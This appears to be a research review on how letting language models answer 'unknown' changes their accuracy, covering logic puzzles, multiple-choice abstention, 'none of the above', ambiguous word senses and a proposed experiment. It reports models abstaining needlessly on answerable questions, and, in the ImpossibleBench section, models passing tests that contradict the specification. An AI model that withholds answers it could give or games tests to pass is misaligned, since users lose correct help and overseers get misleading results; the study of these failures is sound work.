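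The instruction may also explain why multiple-choice questions gave such different results. The multiple-choice prompt only told the model to select one of the options, and never suggested that a question might lack an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested a multiple-choice prompt that did. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions right when it had to choose one of four answers. The researchers then added an option to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%, although every question had a correct answer. The model and questions were different from those in the logic experiment, but the result shows that models can also abstain too often on multiple-choice questions.

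### When "unknown" is a claim about the question

In these logic puzzles, "Unknown" means that the facts don't settle whether the conclusion is true, not that the model doesn't know. That claim is false for every puzzle in the main test, so a model that chooses "Unknown" may simply have made a mistake in its reasoning.

In the puzzle about Kendra, for example, GPT-5.4-nano was first given two options. It combined four facts to show that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, and concluded that Kendra was presidential. With three options, it looked for a fact stating outright that the greenbottle was a thirstiness, found none and answered "Unknown". The extra option seems to have let it stop searching too early. Models also chose "Unknown" more often when a proof needed more steps, as expected if they sometimes failed to find it.

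Ling and colleagues then asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the question was too difficult for them or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models said it was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases. The researchers see this as a failure of self-knowledge. But a model that has just said the facts don't settle a conclusion would be inconsistent if it then said the question was too difficult for it. The follow-up also came in the same conversation, which may have encouraged the model to defend its answer.

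In one of the paper's examples from FOLIO, "Unknown" may be right. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The model has to judge the hypothesis that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. If "either … or" means one but not both, Jack is not a phone and the hypothesis is false, which is the dataset's answer. If it allows both, the premises don't rule out that Jack is also an iPhone, and the correct answer is "Uncertain".

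GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain" because the premises did not imply that Jack was an iPhone. Ling and colleagues say that its reasoning supported "False", but a statement that the premises don't imply may still be true. The model may have correctly answered a literal reading of the premise that the puzzle's writer did not intend.

### Knowledge or lucky guesses

When a model had chosen "Unknown" on a puzzle, the researchers asked it again and told it to choose "True" or "False". The models got about 66% of these puzzles right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is the strongest evidence that models chose "Unknown" on some puzzles they could have answered correctly.

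Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model can solve a share k of the puzzles and guesses the rest with even odds, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. For an accuracy of 66%, k is 0.32. On this estimate, the models could solve about a third of the puzzles they had answered with "unknown", or 11 of every 100 puzzles in the test.

Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and call 32% a lower bound, but the true share could be smaller because a model with partial clues could guess better than a coin toss without knowing the answer. The second prompt also helped by telling the model that the puzzle could be solved and that it should pay more attention.

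The original run gives a lower estimate. The models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the puzzles, which lowered their accuracy by 19.8 points. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally answered about 57% of those puzzles correctly. The same formula then gives a known share of 15% of those puzzles, or about 5 of every 100 puzzles in the test.

Accuracy on the second attempt varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4%, depending on the model and the puzzle set. The lowest figure was for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it had chosen "Unknown" on 69.4% of the puzzles, the highest rate of any case. Its 52.5% is not reliably different from guessing, so the model could have solved few of those puzzles without guessing. At the other extreme, 83.4% implies that a model could have solved, without guessing, about two thirds of the puzzles it had answered "Unknown".

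A user who wanted a reliable answer loses very little when "unknown" replaces a lucky guess.

### Reading the reasoning and the layers

If a model reaches the right answer in its reasoning but then writes "Unknown", the reasoning should still support the right answer. Ling and colleagues gave each piece of written reasoning to a separate program that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. The program failed to find the correct answer in 34.4% of the reasoning when the model had two options and 37.0% when it had three. This 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the fall in accuracy, so they argue that the "Unknown" option mainly affects the final answer.

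The result is much weaker for puzzles where models chose "Unknown". The program classified 40.6% of the models' reasoning on these puzzles as supporting the correct answer, 37.4% as supporting the opposite answer and the rest as supporting neither. The first two figures are too close to show that the models had usually worked out the correct answer, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge.

Ling and colleagues also studied three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They converted its internal vectors at each layer into probabilities for the next word and measured how much the third option raised the probability of "Unknown". The increase came mostly in the last 8 of 33 layers. It was largest in the version trained on example answers to instructions, smaller in the version without further training, and almost absent in the version trained only by reinforcement learning. They infer that a late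 step overrides an answer the model has already reached, and that instruction training is the main cause.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Only the three-option prompt contained the word "Unknown" and an instruction on when to choose it. A model trained to follow instructions should give a word a higher probability when the prompt lists it as a permitted answer. The experiment also didn't check whether the earlier layers contained the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that components favouring abstention also tend to act late when a question really is unanswerable, so lateness is not a sign of error.

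### Signs of real uncertainty

Ling and colleagues tested 600 more puzzles for which "Unknown" was correct. The models chose it on 85.1% of these, compared with 34.5% of the puzzles with a true or false answer. So their choice depended on the puzzle as well as on the extra option.

The models' choices were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the abandoned puzzles three times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them. This rules out random variation as the main cause, but a model that found a puzzle hard would probably also give the same answer each time.

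In Google's open Gemma family, larger instruction-trained models chose "Unknown" less often. At the two smallest sizes, instruction training raised both accuracy and needless abstention, with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention on FLD for each point of accuracy gained. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, accuracy still improved, but the extra abstention nearly disappeared. Ling and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model equally whether it abstains because a question has no answer or because the question is hard, but they didn't test this.

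In experiments on why models abstain, GPT-4o's confidence in its answer, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, topic or wording did. The researchers then added or subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence in Gemma 27B. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the pattern subtracted to 7.0% with it added. They had partly defined "high confidence" by how strongly the model preferred an answer to abstaining, so some of this effect was built in.

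The two sets of findings are compatible. The option and the instructions around it may determine how readily a model abstains, while its confidence determines which questions it leaves unanswered. However, GPT-4o often abstained on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The cautious prompt removed 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so selective accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

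### Models that take the option whenever they see it

Some very small models choose an abstention option even on ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to four-option science questions that all had an answer. The last column of the table divides the loss in accuracy by the share of questions on which the model abstained, which gives a rough estimate of the fraction of those questions it would have got right without the option.

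| Model | Chose "Cannot be determined" | Accuracy lost | Abandoned questions it would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 36.5% | 8 points | 22% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 93.4% | 23 points | 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 58.8% | 17 points | 29% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, after training on some "unknown" answers | 38.7% | 19 points | 49% |

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the first three models seem to have answered "unknown" on questions where they had mostly been guessing. The fourth answered "unknown" on many questions it could answer correctly without guessing.

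That model's training data included a small share of questions from a test of social bias, in which "unknown" is the fair answer when a text gives no reason to pick one person over another. Rath paired each of these with a similar question that did have an answer, but the model still became more likely to choose an abstention option in general. In the most extreme case, a model trained on unpaired "unknown" answers got 75% of easier science questions right without an abstention option. When the option was available, the model chose "Cannot be determined" 95.4% of the time and got only 4% right.

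Needless abstention was much rarer with the instruction that Li and Gu tested, which permitted abstention without listing it as an answer. Training their 4-billion-parameter model on a single unanswerable problem, with no such instruction in the prompt, made it much better at abstaining when it should, but also led it to abstain needlessly on 3.2% of answerable questions.

### "None of the above"

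"None of the above" is more specific than "unknown" because it means that every listed answer is wrong. Models can choose it when a listed answer is right, which resembles excessive abstention, or fail to choose it when every listed answer is wrong, which is over-commitment.

Studies that measure both kinds of error mostly find that models fail to choose "unknown" or "none of the above" when they should more often than they choose it when another answer is correct. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" on 58% of the questions where it was correct and about 6% of those where it wasn't. *DialToM* (2026), which asks models to predict how a conversation will continue, found corresponding rates of 73–86% and 4–11% for the small model Mistral Nemo.

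Even a correct choice may not show understanding. On the finance questions in *RealFin* (2026), some models chose "none of the above" as a safe option, and their explanations did not identify what was missing.

Models that can answer a question correctly can still fail to detect when the correct answer is missing from the options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers", and the accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 points. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that training a model on such questions raised its accuracy on them to 57.7%, still well below its accuracy on standard questions. According to *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), models sometimes keep recalculating until their result matches a listed number.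 This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

The wording of the permission makes a large difference here. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 maths questions and let models abstain. They first excluded questions with a second correct option, such as one that offered both 1:4 and the equivalent 15:60. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on questions they had previously answered correctly every time.

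| Model | "If none of the given choices is correct" | "If you are unsure" | Scoring rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% | 32.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6% | 48.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% | 65.0% | 75.7% |

With the most specific instruction, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect. A model that has calculated an answer and can't find it in the list may not be unsure. But Kim and Jung did not offer the option to abstain on questions that still had a correct answer, so their results don't show whether the better instruction also makes models abstain more often when they shouldn't.

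### Requests without a list of options

The 34.5% abstention rate from the logic puzzles can't be applied to requests for examples, which usually don't include a list of options. A model that often chooses a listed "unknown" may abstain much less when it writes its own reply. In Rath's tests of social bias, a model trained on the output of Gemma 2 9B chose "unknown" on 59% of the questions where the text gave no reason to pick either person. When Rath removed the options, none of the models trained on a larger model's output declined more than 5.5% of the time, though they often hedged by naming both people.

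Models can also abstain too often on open questions. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Models that abstained more often on these also tended to abstain more often on real ones. Six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the invented thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that presupposes it exists.

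The early stopping in the Kendra puzzle may also occur when a prompt asks for examples. Finding an example also takes a search, and a model allowed to say "unknown" might stop after rejecting a few candidates. The advantage of naming the exact situation may carry over too, so "If nothing meets the description, say so" could work better than "say 'unknown' if you are unsure". However, Kim and Jung tested only multiple-choice questions.

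Open requests mostly avoid the problem of lucky guesses. A model choosing between "True" and "False" will be right half the time by chance, but it will rarely guess an example that meets several demanding conditions. Researchers could therefore repeat the second-attempt test with open requests that have a known answer. They would take the requests to which a model replied "unknown", ask again without permitting that reply or hinting that an answer exists, and check whether the new example meets the description as intended. A high success rate would be much better evidence of withheld knowledge than 66% on true-or-false questions.

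## Whether "unknown" stops answers that fit only the words

Permitting "unknown" gives a model an alternative to guessing when it is uncertain. Whether this prevents examples that fit only the words therefore depends on whether the model is uncertain about those examples. No published experiment seems to test this directly, but there are arguments on both sides and experiments on related tasks.

### Four situations

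Suppose someone who wants a financial firm asks for "a bank that holds no money and never closes". How permission to answer "unknown" should affect the model's answer depends on whether such a firm exists and whether the model knows of one.

| Situation | Best reply | What permission should do |
|---|---|---|
| A firm fits, and the model knows it | The firm's name | Nothing, since "unknown" would lose a right answer |
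| A firm fits, but the model doesn't know it | "I don't know" | Turn a wrong answer into the best reply |
| No firm fits, but a riverbank does | "There is no such firm" | Turn a wrong answer into a harmless but less informative reply |
| Nothing fits in any sense | "Nothing fits" | Turn a wrong answer into a harmless but less informative reply |

When the model knows a suitable firm, permission can still displace the correct answer, as Ling and colleagues found with logic puzzles.

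Even when a suitable firm exists, a model that can't name it may still be able to name a riverbank. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points out that a model may be able to answer an ambiguous question under one valid interpretation but not another. If the question could be about either of two films, for example, the model may have information about only one. A riverbank can therefore be the only answer a model has, whether or not a suitable firm exists. It is wrong in both cases, and the model often can't determine which case applies.

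Permission to answer "unknown" seems most likely to help when nothing fits the request, as with "a bank that pays interest and slopes down to the water". Even then, a model may not use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* measured how confident models were in the reply "I don't know" at several points in their reasoning. Models that later invented an answer were less confident in that reply than models that later abstained.

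### Why permission may not help

A model that checks each candidate against the description has a reason to answer "unknown" if they all fail. But if it takes "bank" to mean land beside a river, the north bank of the Loire passes every check, and the model has no obvious reason to abstain.

The usual theory of when to abstain doesn't cover this mistake. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They leave such cases out of their definition of an error because nobody can identify the mistake from the prompt and the reply alone.

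Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, so that answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model is 99% sure that its example fits the words in one sense, but there is only a 20% chance that the asker meant that sense, and the example fails in every other sense. The example then has about a 20% chance of being right, and giving it has an expected score of about −2.2 points. A model that considered only the fit to the words would put the expected score at 0.96 and answer.

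- **Chance of being right:** 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, or 19.8%
- **Average score from answering:** 0.198 × 1 − 0.802 × 3 = −2.208, or about −2.2 points
- **Average score as it looks to a model that checks only the words:** 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.96 points

The model should abstain, but answering looks almost as good as a certain success. Checking the example more carefully would hardly help, since even proving that it fits the words would raise the average score only from −2.208 to −2.2. Answering would be worthwhile only if the chance that the asker meant that sense were above about 76% (0.75 ÷ 0.99).

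Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems show the same weakness in a real system. Its checker held back most of its responses, but most of the technically correct answers that passed did not address the intended problem, partly because Feng and colleagues had not supplied the site's definitions. A checker that looks for mistakes in a proof can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. However, this checker filtered finished answers, and a model allowed to abstain might consider the question as well as the proof.

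*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that standard measures of uncertainty, such as how much a model's answers vary, predicted errors better when combined with a signal of whether the question was ambiguous. This suggests that the standard measures don't fully capture the risk of answering the wrong interpretation. The evidence is general and doesn't show how confident models are when they misread a particular word.

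### Confident answers to descriptions that fit two things

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 210 descriptions, each containing only details that a little-known target shared with a more popular alternative. The model could get the details that set the target apart by questioning a simulated user, who answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know". At each step, the model could search the web, ask the user a question or give its final answer.

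GPT-5 did best of the 17 models but found the target only 13.7% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the researchers supplied the missing details at the start. The models were also badly overconfident. GPT-5's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, was 68.7 when it had to ask for the details and 21.4 when it already had them.

These results support the idea that a model can be confident in an answer that meets every stated condition but isn't what the asker wanted. However, the descriptions were ambiguous because they left out information, not because they used words with two senses, and the researchers reworded each one to check that its phrasing wasn't the cause. They also revised any question that at least two of three models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking for details, so the low scores are partly by design.

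### Why permission may help

A model may also use an unusual sense of a word because the prompt seems to require an example. The search agent that offered 1729 as a cube number used the term loosely only after finding no true example. If the prompt had said that "nothing fits" was acceptable, the agent might have given that answer.

The two arguments describe different orders of events. Permission to answer "unknown" could change the outcome if a model first searches for a firm and turns to riverbanks only when it finds none. But if the model retrieves a riverbank first, it may never detect a problem.

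The closest experiment is about programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks in which the automatic tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, the correct count was 2, but an altered test required 3. The instructions were to follow the specification, so any program that passed all the tests violated them. The tests are like the wording of a request, and the specification is like what the asker meant.

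On 349 tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 passed the contradictory tests 54% of the time and o3 49%. When the models could end a task by submitting a phrase that flagged it for a human, the rates fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option only slightly reduced the models' success on ordinary tasks.

The original prompt had already told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but the system made them continue for a fixed number of turns. Letting them actually stop seems to have helped much more than only telling them to, which suggests that some of the bad answers came from pressure to continue.

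The experiment is only partly comparable to the word-sense case. Models were told to use the new option when they found errors in the task, which gave them permission but also hinted that errors might exist. A model could also find the conflict by comparing the tests with the specification, whereas nothing in the bank request contradicts the riverbank reading. The experiment therefore suggests that permission helps a model that understands the request but is under pressure to answer. It doesn't show that permission helps a model that has misread the request.

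Training can have a similar effect. On one logic puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained without a penalty for errors gave wrong answers 62.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for a version trained with one. The second version also pointed out contradictions in its reasoning, which was unusual. In 44 abstentions that the researchers examined, the stated reason was a lack of time or effort in 59% and a dead end in the reasoning in only 14%.

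### Instructions about the meaning of the request

Other instructions deal with the sense of the words more directly than permission does.

| Instruction | What it does about the riverbank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended sense | Rules it out | The asker has to foresee the ambiguity |
| Rule out wordplay | Rules it out if the model regards it as wordplay | A model that has misread "bank" won't think it is playing with words |
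| Check every condition under one fixed reading | Rules it out if the model fixes the financial sense | The model may fix the wrong sense |
| Name the reading used | Makes the mistake easy to see | The wrong answer remains |
| Allow "nothing fits" | Offers a more exact reply than "unknown" | The riverbank appears to fit |
| Ask a question first | Lets the asker rule it out | The model has to notice the ambiguity |

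Stating the intended sense is the most reliable of these methods. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues showed this with older models in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. Each test sentence had two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location, and people and models had to sort the sentences by one of them. When they saw two worked examples that fitted either feature, people and many models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. When the instruction named the feature, people were almost always right and OpenAI's best models came close. Most of the other models still did poorly, so a clear instruction helps only if the model can follow it.

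An instruction to settle on one reading before checking the conditions would have ruled out 1729, if the agent had written "a cube number is a whole number multiplied by itself twice" and kept to that definition. The instruction would not help a model that starts with the wrong meaning, such as "a bank is the land beside a river". No published study seems to have tested this instruction, or one that rules out wordplay, on requests for examples.

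The phrase "if nothing fits" has the same weakness as "unknown", because a model that has found a riverbank may count it as a fit. "If no financial firm fits, say so" avoids this because it also states the intended sense. An asker who hasn't noticed that "bank" is ambiguous could write "if nothing fits in the sense I most likely mean", which at least directs the model to consider which sense is intended.

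### Asking which meaning the user intended

Models seldom ask for clarification on their own. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, ten models answered 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Between 80% and 95% of replies contained only an answer, with no question or refusal. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in no more than about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. When the researchers asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

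These are older models, but newer search agents have similar trouble. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that even the stronger ones often fail to recognise ambiguity during a search or to ask useful questions about it.

Requiring a model to ask questions before answering can help. When Deng and colleagues made GPT-5 ask at least eight, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%, but Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly. Without this requirement, most of GPT-5's errors came from answering after few or no questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 usually searched and asked questions but still chose the wrong candidate.

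A model can ask questions often and still fail if they are the wrong questions. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its steps but found the target only 7% of the time. A general instruction to ask questions may therefore help less than one that tells the model what to find out, such as "ask which sense of the word I mean".

Developers can also train models to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked for more information on 85.6% of vague instructions. It chose correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Because this overall figure is lower than the one for vague instructions, the agent must have asked an unnecessary question on more than 16% of the clear ones. The vague instructions in this test lacked details and did not necessarily contain a word with two senses.

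### Listing the interpretations

A model can respond to an ambiguous request without an extra turn by stating each interpretation and answering it. Saparina and Lapata compared a prompt that asked for this with training that rewarded it. One request was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave every valid answer to an ambiguous request.

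| Model and method | Database requests | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, prompt only | 3.8% | 45.5% |
| 235 billion parameters, prompt only | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 74.1% | 61.0% |

A small trained model did much better at this than a far larger model that was only prompted. On the database requests, the trained model gave at least one valid answer 92.4% of the time. People who checked a sample judged that over 90% of the model's stated interpretations matched the accompanying answers, so a user could usually see how the model had interpreted the request.

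However, the trained model often added interpretations to questions that had only one meaning, so only 40.7% of its answers to unambiguous questions about a passage were correct. The prompted models had the same problem. If someone asks for a bank and means a financial firm, an extra riverbank with a clear label is a minor nuisance, but a riverbank as the only answer is useless.

Saparina and Lapata's method also scored higher than an earlier one that asks clarifying questions, at 83.0% versus 75.1% on a measure of similarity to the correct answer. The two methods used different models, so this doesn't prove that listing interpretations is better than asking. The datasets contain several kinds of ambiguity, many of them about what a pronoun refers to or how a sentence is structured, so the figures may not apply to words with two senses.

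The model sometimes mistakenly gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer. Some training examples had "Unknown" as a correct answer, and the model learned to overuse it. A prompt that asks for interpretations and permits "unknown" could encourage the same overuse, since "unknown" is easier to produce than a list of meanings.

### An experiment on permission and word senses

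A direct test would use requests that have a literal but unintended answer, and allow the model to answer "unknown" in only some of the prompts. Mathematics is a good source of such requests because one can prove that nothing fits the intended meaning. For example, the asker might call a sequence "complete" in the strong sense, meaning that every large enough whole number is still a sum of distinct terms after any finite number of terms are removed.

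| Request | Fits in the weak sense | Fits in the strong sense |
|---|---|---|
| A complete sequence of odd numbers | 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on | 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on |
| A complete sequence in which each term is double the one before | 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | Nothing |
| A complete sequence in which each term is three times the one before | Nothing | Nothing |

The odd numbers work in both senses because every large odd number is a term and every large even number is the sum of two different terms. This remains true after removing any finite number of terms. No doubling sequence is strongly complete, because removing its first term leaves only even numbers. A tripling sequence fails in both senses because every term after the first is a multiple of 3, so the sums leave at most two of the three possible remainders when divided by 3.

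The powers of 2 are therefore a literal but unintended answer to the doubling request. A fair test would give each request enough context to make the intended sense clear without defining the word. Researchers could show the requests to people who know the subject and discard any they read differently. The test should also include everyday words such as "bank", since models may have learned mathematical definitions especially well.

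In the remaining requests, an example exists but the model doesn't know it. Which requests these are differs from model to model. To find them, researchers could spell out the intended sense and ask the model for an example several times. A request belongs in this group if experts know of an example and the model never produces it.

Each model would then receive every request under four prompts: one with no addition, one that permits "unknown", one that warns that some requests have no good answer, and one that does both. This would separate the effect of permitting "unknown" from that of the warning. A fifth prompt could state the intended sense. Graders would record whether each reply was a suitable example, one that fit only the words, some other wrong answer, "nothing fits", "unknown" or a question.

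Suppose, with invented numbers, that without permission to answer "unknown", a model gives a wrong example for 40% of the requests that nothing fits, and a literal but unintended one for 40% of the requests where only the unintended sense has an example. If permission lowers these rates to 10% and 38%, it helps when no example exists but hardly ever when one fits only the words. If the rates fall to 10% and 12%, the model was giving most of its literal answers because the prompt seemed to require an example. Requests with a known, suitable example would show how often permission leads the model to answer "unknown" when it would otherwise have answered correctly.

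A test comparing two separate groups of requests would need about 350 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of answers that fit only the words. It would probably need fewer if each request were run with both prompts.

Researchers could also ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely its example is to fit the words and how likely it is that the asker meant that sense. If the model answers 99% to the first question and 95% to the second for a literal but unintended example, it has misread the request, and stating the intended sense should help more than permitting "unknown". If its second answer is 20% but it offers the example anyway, it has the information it needs to abstain and isn't using it. The prompts should not give the model a competing goal, which could lead it to use a loophole, as in the experiments by Choi and colleagues.
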